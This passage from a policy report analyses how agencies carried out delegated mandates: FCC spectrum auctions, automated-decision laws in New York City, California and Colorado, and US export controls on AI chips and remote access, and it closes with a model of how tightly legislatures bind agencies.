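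Specific commands may even weaken general ones. In 2019 the FCC opened a tribal window for a different band, and 176 tribes gained access to frequencies through it. When it refused to open one for the leftover AWS-3 licences in July 2025, it cited the 18-month deadline and Congress's order to use the proceeds to repay up to $3.08 billion borrowed to remove Chinese equipment from American networks. The wireless industry's trade association added that section 309(j) requires auctions. Tribal groups relied on the same section, which refers to the Act's goal of providing service to all the people of the United States. Neither side could show that its aim took priority, but only the case against a window was backed by a specific deadline and sum of money.

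The deadline in the 2025 law is tight as well. LexBlog's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Auction Framework, Seeks Comment on Bidding Procedures* (2026) gives April 27, 2027 as the tentative start of bidding, 68 days before the deadline. The auction that ended in January 2015 took 77 days. Auction lengths vary a good deal, so this one may well finish in time, but a short postponement could make the FCC miss the deadline even though its order exceeds the floor.

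Congress set a deadline for the auction to end, but the frequencies cannot be put to use until satellite operators clear them, and Congress left that schedule to the FCC. Operators have until December 30, 2030 to clear the 75 largest markets covered by the order, which hold about 70 percent of the population, and until June 30, 2031 to clear the rest. The FCC tied the first date to a deadline for airlines to refit their altimeters, and it says the schedule is faster than the companies involved had expected.

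## City and state rules on automated decisions

The FCC's 100 MHz floor was easy to check because it was a number. Laws on automated decisions apply only when software contributes enough to a decision about a person, and legislators have so far defined "enough" only in words. Such software ranks job applicants, scores borrowers and recommends tenants to landlords, usually with a human involved. New York City, California and Colorado each ended up with an agency deciding how much the human's involvement matters.

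### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It was one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

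The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. In the agency's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), so the women's "impact ratio" (their selection rate divided by the men's) is 0.979. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows the use of a tool with a very low one, though other discrimination laws still apply. It instead gives the public information about tools, but only those that meet its definition.

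The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It excludes tools that neither support such decisions nor materially affect people, such as spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets. The Council did not define "substantially assist" or expressly ask anyone else to. The law mentions rules only in its section on penalties, so the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on its general rulemaking power to define the term.

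Under DCWP's rule, which took effect on July 5, 2023, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if one of these is true:

- the employer relies on its output alone;
- the output carries more weight than any other single criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person.

Suppose a hospital hires nurses using three marks, each out of 100. An interview counts for 45 percent of the total, a software score for 40 percent and a skills test for 15 percent. One applicant gets 80 in the interview, 80 in the test and 50 from the software, for a total of 68. Another gets 70, 80 and 90, for a total of 79.5, and is hired. The first applicant did better in the interview and equally well in the test, but lost the job because of the software score.

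The tool still escapes the audit because the interview carries five points more weight. The applicant might argue that the software overruled the interviewer, but the hospital would reply that nobody had reached a conclusion before it added up the marks. The hospital could go further and use two tools weighted at 30 percent each, with the interview at 40 percent. Software would then supply 60 percent of the total, though neither tool would outweigh the interview.

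The rule still covers some important uses. An employer that lets software discard half the applications before anyone reads them is relying on the output alone, and DCWP's example shows that such early screening needs an audit. A test based on weights is also easier to apply than the word "substantially". When DCWP revised the definition in December 2022, it said only that it wanted "greater focus", and in the final version it widened the related definition of machine learning.

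The law covers tools that substantially assist a decision, but DCWP's rule covers only those that are the most important factor. A score that makes up 40 percent of the total and changes who gets the job is substantial assistance in any ordinary sense, even if another factor counts for more. It has little in common with the exempt tools the Council listed, such as calculators and spam filters. DCWP also had no specific grant of power to support the narrower rule. On the coverage measure, the rule appears to fall short of the statute, although a judge could decide that "substantially" left the agency some choice.

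### What the auditors found

DCWP began enforcing the law when its rule took effect, six months after the date the Council had set for the law to take effect. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective". The 17 instances are unproven, but so large a difference is hard to explain only by the auditors being stricter.

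DCWP relied largely on complaints and received two in the two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the agency. Better call handling would help only so much, because applicants are often unaware that software has screened them, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The fire-alarm theory of oversight assumes that the people harmed will notice, but telling applicants about the software is one of the duties that employers neglect.

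Researchers have also had trouble finding the audits. In January 2024 a team from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society published *Null Compliance*. Its 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) tried to collect every audit made public between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116.

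These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. Some use no such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition, as the hospital's does. Employers make that judgement privately and do not have to report it, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from a violator, and DCWP can do so only by opening an investigation. The narrow definition therefore adds a shortfall of its own and makes the enforcement shortfall harder to measure.

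DCWP promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but it has not announced a change to the definition. In July 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page on the city's rules website still showed the 2023 version. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the rules it plans to write or amend between July 2026 and June 2027, including rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, self-storage and horse-drawn cabs. None of them covers hiring tools, though the agency could still add one that does.

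### California's mandate from the voters

In November 2020 California's voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules under it. The proposition required the agency to issue regulations on "access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of automated decision-making technology, "including profiling". Access means that people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision and its likely outcome for them. The proposition set a deadline of July 1, 2022 for final rules. It defined profiling broadly, as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their work performance, health, interests or movements, but it did not define automated decision-making technology.

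The agency published its first draft in November 2023 and began formal rulemaking a year later, already more than two years late. Its definition changed a great deal along the way:

| Version | What the software must do | The hospital's 40 percent score |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, November 2023 | Make or execute a decision, or facilitate a human one | Covered |
| Formal proposal, November 2024 | Execute a decision, or replace or "substantially facilitate" a human one, for example as a key factor | Almost certainly covered |
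| Final rules, September 2025 | Replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Not covered if a qualified person really reviews it |

As well as decisions about individuals, the 2024 proposal covered some profiling for behavioural advertising, which targets people based on what they do online, and some uses of personal data to train AI systems. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member of the agency and the property developer who had sponsored Proposition 24, cast the only vote against sending the proposal out for comment.

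In February 2025, 18 state legislators wrote to the agency that Proposition 24 gave it no power over AI and that AI was a matter for the Legislature. In April Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to keep within its mandate and warned about the cost to California's technology industry. In May the board narrowed the rules, dropping the provisions on behavioural advertising and training. Staff estimated that about 90 percent of the businesses the automated-decision rules would have covered no longer had to comply. The board adopted the narrowed rules in July, and the state office that reviews regulations approved them on September 23, 2025. That month the Legislature also passed a statute on frontier models.

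Under the final text, software substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. From January 1, 2027, a business using covered software must give notice beforehand, explain its decisions on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result, with some exceptions.

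### Which way did California drift?

The legislators were right that the proposal went too far in places. A right to opt out of a business's *use* of decision-making technology does not obviously cover how the business trains a model. Their broader claim, that the agency had no power over AI, is much weaker. Software that scores job applicants can be both AI and automated decision-making technology, and nothing in Proposition 24 exempts it for being AI.

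Consumer groups replied that the voters had written broad text and that the narrowing was the real drift. Their best evidence is the phrase "including profiling". Profiling means evaluating a person, and an evaluation is still automated if a manager reads it before deciding. On this reading, the voters wanted people to be able to refuse the hospital's software score, while the final rules let the hospital keep using it as long as a competent interviewer makes the final decision. The voters' definition of profiling also supports the groups on advertising, because it mentions predicting a person's interests.

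On the other hand, "automated decision-making" can naturally mean decisions that a machine makes. The voters also left the term for the agency to define, so both the 2024 and 2025 thresholds are probably within its discretion. If so, neither side has shown that the coverage of ordinary hiring and lending decisions drifted from the statute, and the case for overreach applies only to marginal cases under the earlier proposal, which never took effect. The evidence of delay is much clearer. The agency finished the rules almost 39 months after the voters' deadline, and they will start to apply about four and a half years after it.

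Voters enacted the statute, which affects how much weight the letters deserve. Proposition 24 has no committee report, so evidence of its purpose has to come from its text, its enacted findings and the material the state sent to voters. The 18 legislators, out of 120, who signed in February 2025 were outsiders to the original bargain, since no legislator took part in it. Mactaggart had a better claim to know what the drafters intended, but millions of people voted on the text without knowing what he had in mind.

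The Legislature also could not freely change the mandate. Proposition 24 lets it amend the law by an ordinary majority, but only in ways that are consistent with the law's purpose and further it. A bill abolishing the opt-out would have invited a lawsuit, a risk that a letter to the agency did not carry. Newsom also had influence because the governor appoints two of the board's five members. This pressure, an example of coalitional drift, stopped some overreach but also left many Californians without protections that the law's text would have allowed.

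### What Colorado delegated

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law would have required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care (Byte Back, 2026), but it never took effect. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from January 1, 2027.

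The new law covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public services. A business must tell people in advance that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the software's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review to the extent commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

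The legislature set a two-part test for material influence. What the software produces has to be a "non-de minimis factor", and it has to make a difference to what the business decides. The law leaves out minor uses, such as clerical work. The attorney general must issue rules on the explanations and on the rights to correction and review by January 1, 2027. The attorney general may also issue rules clarifying "materially influence," and the law lists the tools available for doing so, including presumptions and illustrative examples.

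Anyone checking the Colorado rules can look up which provision authorises each one and whether it requires the rule ("shall") or permits it ("may"). The New York City Council gave the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) no comparable provisions.

### Two tests for material influence

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law published draft rules with two alternative tests of when an output is too minor to count, and asked for public comment on them. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) says that both tests draw on the wording of the act and on how Colorado law interprets "de minimis". Under the first, an output does not count only if its effect on the decision is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it does not count if it is not a "substantial factor", which may be the case when other factors played a significantly larger role. Fisher Phillips'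 *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* pointed out that the choice of test would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

Industry groups had asked for a high threshold. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's standard of "replace or substantially replace". The department's October 6 interim draft adopted the substantial-factor test, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

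The hospital's software would clearly count under the trivial-factor test because it carried 40 percent of the weight. Under the substantial-factor test, the hospital could argue that the interview and skills test together outweighed the software by 60 to 40. But both of the department's tests include a presumption that an output influenced a decision if it concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome is consistent with it. The hospital rejected the applicant whom the software marked down, so the presumption applies. The hospital could try to rebut it by pointing to its interviews, but this applicant had done better in the interview than the person it hired. Colorado would therefore probably reach a case that New York's rule misses, even under the more lenient of Colorado's two tests.

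The substantial-factor test still fits the statute poorly. "Non-de minimis" ordinarily means more than trivial, and the legislature confirmed that meaning by excluding uses that are "incidental, trivial, or clerical". An output can be more than trivial without being substantial, and the act covers such outputs while the draft does not. The legislature specifically allowed the attorney general to "clarify the application" of the definition, and that grant deserves respect, but raising a threshold is more than clarifying it. If the final rules keep this test, they will probably fall short on coverage.

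### Complaints from both sides

The Chamber welcomed the substantial-factor test and argued that other parts of the draft go beyond the statute. Its complaints vary in strength.

It objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a careful reviewer independently agrees with the software. That is a real flaw, though the reviewer can rebut the presumption and the statute expressly permits presumptions. Crenshaw writes that human review under the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, but the act also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, not default to the software's output, and have enough information to understand how the software produced it.

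The Chamber has a stronger case on data sources. The draft would make a business name each source of the personal data behind a decision, including particular data brokers, schools and employers. The statute requires disclosure of the "types, categories, and sources" of the data and lets the attorney general clarify all three, so requiring businesses to name sources is a fair reading. But the draft also presumes that a business knows where its vendors got their information. The statute requires this disclosure only to the extent that the business receives the necessary information from the software's developer. The presumption could make a business responsible for facts it never had, which would make the rule stricter than the statute.

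Consumer groups made the opposite complaint in October, when EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told the department that the rules were a positive step but would let businesses avoid responsibility for harm. Each side seems partly right, since the draft covers too little software and goes too far on one disclosure.

### The deadline, the budget and the lawsuit

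The department took comments until its hearing on October 26, which left it about nine weeks to adopt final rules. The compulsory rules are due on the day businesses must start complying, so an agency could meet its deadline and still give them little time to prepare. The department responded with a cover letter promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber noted that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months.

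Funding may matter more than the promise. The legislature gave the department $46,190 to carry out the act in its first year and assumed that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The legislature did at least require the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, how many cases the office has brought and how many businesses it has given time to correct a violation. New York's law requires no such reports. Colorado's reports won't cover violations that nobody found, and the requirement expires on January 1, 2030, so there may be only two of them.

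A federal lawsuit could also affect the rules. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined on its side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the department's involvement as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The parties knew that the legislature might replace the law, and in April 2026 a magistrate judge accepted their agreement to pause enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI agreed to request the injunction after the attorney general finished the rulemaking.

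That agreement predates the new act, and xAI may need to recast its case because the duty of reasonable care is gone. If the company keeps to the plan, it will return to court once the rules are adopted. The dispute is about whether Colorado may regulate in this way at all, so a win for xAI would not show that the attorney general had strayed from the statute.

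## Export rules on AI chips

The US Commerce Department can change the export rules on AI chips without publishing a draft, taking comments or holding a hearing, all of which Colorado's attorney general did before adopting rules. Companies that object to a change have little chance of getting a judge to review it.

### What the 2018 Act delegates

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the President to control exports of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. The President acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the controlled items, decides who needs a licence and punishes violations. The Act also covers some activities of Americans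 anywhere in the world, even when no item moves, but only those related to subjects such as missiles, nuclear explosives, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services.

Section 4811 of the U.S. Code sets out the Act's policy objectives in ten paragraphs. Commerce should use controls only after fully considering the effect on the economy, and only to the extent necessary. It should focus on core technologies that could pose a serious threat, work with other countries where it can, and protect American leadership in science and manufacturing. People outside the government should be able to tell which items it controls, and the system should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". An eleventh paragraph allows Commerce to use its power "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the other ten.

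The word "all" in the eleventh paragraph probably means that Commerce must take every objective into account. Read literally, it would rule out most controls, because the objectives conflict. A sudden control that the United States imposes alone, for example, may preserve its military lead but hurt its exporters and surprise its allies. Under the looser reading, Commerce is about as free as the FCC, to which Congress gave unranked aims for spectrum auctions, even though "all" looks stricter.

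Section 4821 makes the objectives even harder to enforce. With narrow exceptions, it exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on notice and comment and on court review. Commerce does not have to publish a proposed rule, and a company cannot bring the usual claim that the agency reasoned badly. *Loper Bright* rests on the same review provisions, so it is unclear whether judges must interpret the statute independently when they review these rules, as they now do with others. Courts can probably still hear claims that a control violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the Export Control Reform Act, but such claims are hard to win.

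Instead of these checks, the President must notify one committee in each chamber before amending the export regulations, and explain why. The previous export statute had a similar exemption, but the U.S. Code shows that it also stated Congress's intent that new controls be proposed first, "to the extent practicable". The 2018 Act repealed that statute, and its section on procedure has no equivalent statement. BIS often invites comments, but usually after a rule has taken effect.

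### The AI Diffusion Rule

Since October 2022, BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued a much broader interim final rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended largely on the destination and the buyer. For the first time, it also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy). Companies generally had to comply from May 15, 2025, which was also the last day for comments, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

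A critic could argue that worldwide licensing was not "tailored" and that it strained relations with the allies whose cooperation the Act calls for. BIS could answer that chips reach China through third countries and that the Act does not limit which countries BIS may cover. BIS probably has the stronger argument on the Act's wording, but no court decided the question.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce issued a press release calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive." The department promised a replacement and said it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. On the web page, it said it had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF version it said it had "initiated" one. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

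### The question put to the GAO

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the rescission counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO answered in May 2026 in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

The GAO first separated the planned rescission from the decision not to enforce the rule. Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed to repeal the rule, so there was no final rescission to review. But the decision not to enforce it was complete on the day Commerce announced it.

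The GAO then applied the statutory definition of a rule. The press release was an agency statement because Commerce was using its own statutory power, not just passing on a presidential decision. It applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered, governed future conduct, and changed policy. The Congressional Review Act excludes rules about particular parties, agency management, and internal procedure that does not substantially affect outsiders, but only the third exclusion was a serious possibility.

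Commerce argued that the press release was not final, citing a 2018 appeals court decision on when a company may sue over agency action. The GAO replied that the decision concerned private lawsuits, not Congress's oversight. Commerce also argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. It cited two earlier GAO decisions, one on the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" prosecution of illegal border crossings and one on the end of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico to await their hearings. The GAO said both cases were different because the immigration laws, and the migrants' rights under them, had stayed the same.

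A harder comparison was with an Education Department policy that for twelve months had shielded borrowers who missed student loan payments from the usual penalties. That policy also applied to a whole class of people, and the GAO had held that Congress did not need to review it. But the payments had remained due, interest had kept accruing, and the penalties were to return. Commerce, by contrast, had put the whole Diffusion Rule out of operation, including licence exceptions that would have helped some exporters. The GAO added that Commerce itself had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which does not fit the description of an internal procedure.

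The GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The GAO cannot compel an agency to submit a rule. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, Commerce had not submitted the press release or said whether it would.

### Suspending a rule without a rule

Dropping the Diffusion Rule did not fall short of the Export Control Reform Act, which never required worldwide licences. But the Act does require a clear understanding of which items the government controls, and the way Commerce dropped the rule undermined that. For a year and a half, Commerce enforced controls that differed from those in the published regulations.

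The confusion extended to a control that Commerce wanted to keep. Since November 2023, companies had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the firm was in another country. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations, and after the press release BIS received questions about whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release, that it remained in force.

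Commerce argued in its defence that formal repeal takes time. The GAO seems to have accepted this, citing the notice-and-comment provisions when it described the remaining steps. But section 4821 exempts export controls from those provisions, so BIS could have repealed the rule in a single publication. In November 2025, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), a final rule in the Federal Register, suspended a different export rule for a year. A press release also leaves the text of the regulations unchanged, so Commerce could argue that it did not have to notify the two committees in advance.

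Commerce formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the interim final rule on remote access. It kept some parts, including one licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in a data centre in Malaysia. The company sends data over the internet and gets results back, while the chip stays in Malaysia.

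In 2008 a company asked BIS whether renting out remote access to computers fell under the export rules. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality. But Americans still could not knowingly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. If BIS had allowed a computer's export on condition that nationals of certain countries not use it, even remotely, that condition also still applied when the owner rented the computer out, as long as it was possible to tell which machine a customer was using.

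BIS issued a second opinion on cloud services in 2011 (listed in DeButts, 2014). In its third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS held that a foreign customer who runs software on an American server without downloading it has not received an export.

BIS wrote the first opinion for companies that stored data or ran standard programs for customers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes computing on a far larger scale. It cites reports that Chinese companies could rent computing equal to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and estimates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. The rules stayed the same while their effect changed, as with the FAA's old guidelines for model aircraft.

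### Chip, user or service?

BIS's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication, with comments open until January 19, 2027. Congress gave the licensing power to Commerce, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

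Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. BIS adds together the performance of data centres networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several linked sites.

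Formally, then, the rule controls the chip. The user's nationality and the amount of computing determine whether the chip needs a licence. But BIS also applied the rule to data centres that already have their chips, and there the fit with the statute gets worse:

| Situation | What happens to the chip | Does the 2018 Act cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to a foreign data centre that it knows will serve Chinese firms | It crosses a border | Yes |
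| A foreign data centre starts serving Chinese firms after it has the chips | It stays put, but its use changes | Probably, as an in-country transfer |
| A foreign data centre was already serving them when the rule came out | Nothing | Doubtful |
| A Chinese firm rents chips inside the United States | It never leaves the country | Probably not |

BIS requires data centres that were already serving Chinese firms to get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS seems somewhat cautious here, since it threatens to withhold later shipments rather than declaring the current service illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

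### Does the existing law allow it?

BIS's best argument is that it has always controlled how people use exported items. Congress defined in-country transfer to include a change of end use or end user, and told the President to apply controls whatever the form of the underlying transaction, so the controls should cover renting as well as selling. Under the 2009 opinion itself, conditions on exported hardware could restrict remote use. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made approval of chip sales to China depend partly on the buyer's safeguards against remote access. On this view, BIS can leave cloud services outside the regulations and still refuse to license a chip because of the cloud service it would be used to provide.

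The opposing argument is that BIS is effectively regulating a service. Congress listed the activities to be controlled even when no item moves, and renting out computers is not on the list unless it supports something like a foreign military. BIS had read the rules the same way for almost a decade before Congress passed the 2018 Act, and Congress did not change that reading. If a licence to ship a chip can depend on every later customer of the building that houses it, the limit to "items" has very little effect. The House also saw a need for legislation, voting 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the export statute.

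The House vote is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress enacted. IAPS describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority, which does not concede that BIS had none. Under the statute's text, the licence requirement for new shipments looks safe, and the one for later changes of use is fairly strong. The 90-day demand is the weakest part, because a data centre that keeps operating as before has not exported, re-exported or transferred anything. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the old position on cloud services.

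### The bill

The House bill, H.R. 2683, would settle much of this argument if it became law, but the Senate version, S. 3519, was still in committee in mid-2026. Like the bills on automated vehicles, each will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless it becomes law first.

They differ mainly in which services they cover. The Senate text covers only the rental of raw computing infrastructure, so a Chinese company could avoid it by training its model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines. IAPS recommends covering such platforms too. The November rule does not distinguish between the two kinds of service, but if Congress covered only raw infrastructure, a data centre could argue that BIS now had to do the same.

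The House definition appears to go further and include finished online software, such as chatbots. BIS could then control access to American AI models as well as chips. Commerce has already come close to this without new legislation. By mid-2026 the Commerce Secretary had sent Anthropic a letter stating that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on existing controls on military-intelligence users and defined an export broadly enough to cover moving a model out of the country by any means. IAPS found it unclear whether this included foreigners who used the models online without receiving the weights. Anthropic seems to have assumed that it did, since the company shut off access to the models.

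## Writing the instructions: purpose clauses, criteria and prohibitions

The 2018 export statute covers "items", and much of the argument over rented chips is about what that word includes. A drafter can prevent such arguments by adding detail, which constrains the agency more, or by granting broader power, which constrains it less. Both choices have drawbacks, and a simple model from political science compares them.

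### How tightly to bind the agency

Suppose a statute requires companies to test a product before selling it, and someone has to set the number of days. The right number depends on conditions nobody can foresee when the legislature votes. It will be either 7 or 13, with equal probability, so the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. The legislature's loss is the square of the error, so an error of four days is four times as bad as an error of two.

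If the statute fixes the number at 10, it will be wrong by 3 days whatever happens, for a loss of 9, which is the variance of the conditions. If the legislature delegates instead, the agency learns the conditions before it decides, but it may prefer more testing than the legislature does. An agency with a bias of 2 days will choose 9 or 15, for a loss of 4, which is better than the fixed rule. An agency with a bias of 4 days will choose 11 or 17, for a loss of 16, which is worse. If these are the only two options, the legislature should delegate when the agency's bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the conditions.

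A permitted range improves on both. Suppose the statute lets the agency choose any number from 7 to 13. The agency with a bias of 2 still picks 9 when 7 is right, but it picks 13 when 13 is right because it cannot go higher. Its loss is 4 half the time and 0 the other half.

| Average loss | Agency biased by 2 days | Agency biased by 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| Statute fixes 10 days | 9 | 9 |
| Agency chooses freely | 4 | 16 |
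| Agency chooses between 7 and 13 | 2 | 8 |

The ceiling restrains an agency that leans towards strictness, and the floor restrains one that leans towards leniency, so a drafter who cannot predict the direction should write both. The range doesn't help when an agency's bias is extreme. An agency with a bias of 6 days would choose 13 every time, for an average loss of 18, and the legislature would do better to set the number itself.

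The model leaves out two difficulties that matter for new technology. First, the drafter has to know roughly where the extremes lie, and if the right number turns out to be 25, the ceiling causes the error. Second, an agency's bias changes with its leadership. If it leans 4 days towards strictness under one president and 4 days towards leniency under the next, its average bias is zero, but its average loss is still 16.

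Legislatures seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegates more to executive agencies when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and more to independent commissions when control is divided, according to graduate students' notes on their book (Wikisum, *Epstein and O'Halloran*). In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared health laws across US states and labour laws across parliamentary democracies, using the length of statutes as a rough measure of detail. They argued that legislators write longer laws when they distrust the executive and have the staff to draft them. Both books explain when legislators bind agencies, but neither shows that tightly bound agencies drift less.

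### How much detail Congress gives

In *The Once and Future Legislature*, Bull (2025) measured how much detail Congress puts into its delegations. He collected every major rule federal agencies issued in 2014 and 2018, one year under a Democratic president and one under a Republican. Major rules are mostly those with a yearly economic impact above $100 million. Two law students read the statutory provisions the agencies had cited and independently scored them on 23 measures, six of substance and 17 of procedure.

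On three of the substantive measures, the students graded the detail as high, medium or low. High meant a number, such as a revenue threshold. Medium meant a limit in words, such as a requirement that a standard be technologically feasible. Low meant the agency had almost complete freedom.

| What the provision specifies | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 4.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Coverage | 7.9% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
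| Strictness | 7.4% | 28.8% | 63.7% |

Congress therefore gave at least some guidance on goals and coverage about half the time, but only about a third of the time on strictness. Bull concludes that Congress can give more detail but chooses not to. The study was published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal group that sues agencies over regulation, and it argues that the Supreme Court should require Congress to be more specific.

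Bull's numbers are useful whatever one thinks of that proposal, though the percentages imply a sample of only about 83 statutes, and he does not report how often the two students agreed. His conclusion is weaker, because Congress may have written detailed statutes where the facts were stable and vague ones where they were not, as the model recommends. If so, its success with the first group does not show that it could have written detailed statutes for the second. Bull replies that even in a complex field, Congress can set the method for finding an answer without setting the answer. This is a fair point about criteria, but his study does not test whether agencies followed the detailed statutes more faithfully than the vague ones.

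### Purpose clauses

The loosest instruction is the purpose clause, enacted text that states what the statute is for. Shobe's *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes* found that 21 percent of the laws Congress passed from 1985 to 2011 contained purposes or findings about the problem, as did 63 percent of those at least 20 pages long. Legislators' political staff usually write these passages, although the professional drafters who write most of the rest of the statute advise against including them.

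Courts use enacted findings and purposes inconsistently. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "actual damages" under a 1974 privacy law did not include compensation for mental distress. It never mentioned that one of the law's enacted purposes was to let people sue for "any damages" that agencies caused deliberately. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), by contrast, the Court used findings and purposes to narrow a ban on discrimination because of age. It held that the ban did not protect younger workers from employers who favoured older ones, although the words seemed to cover both.

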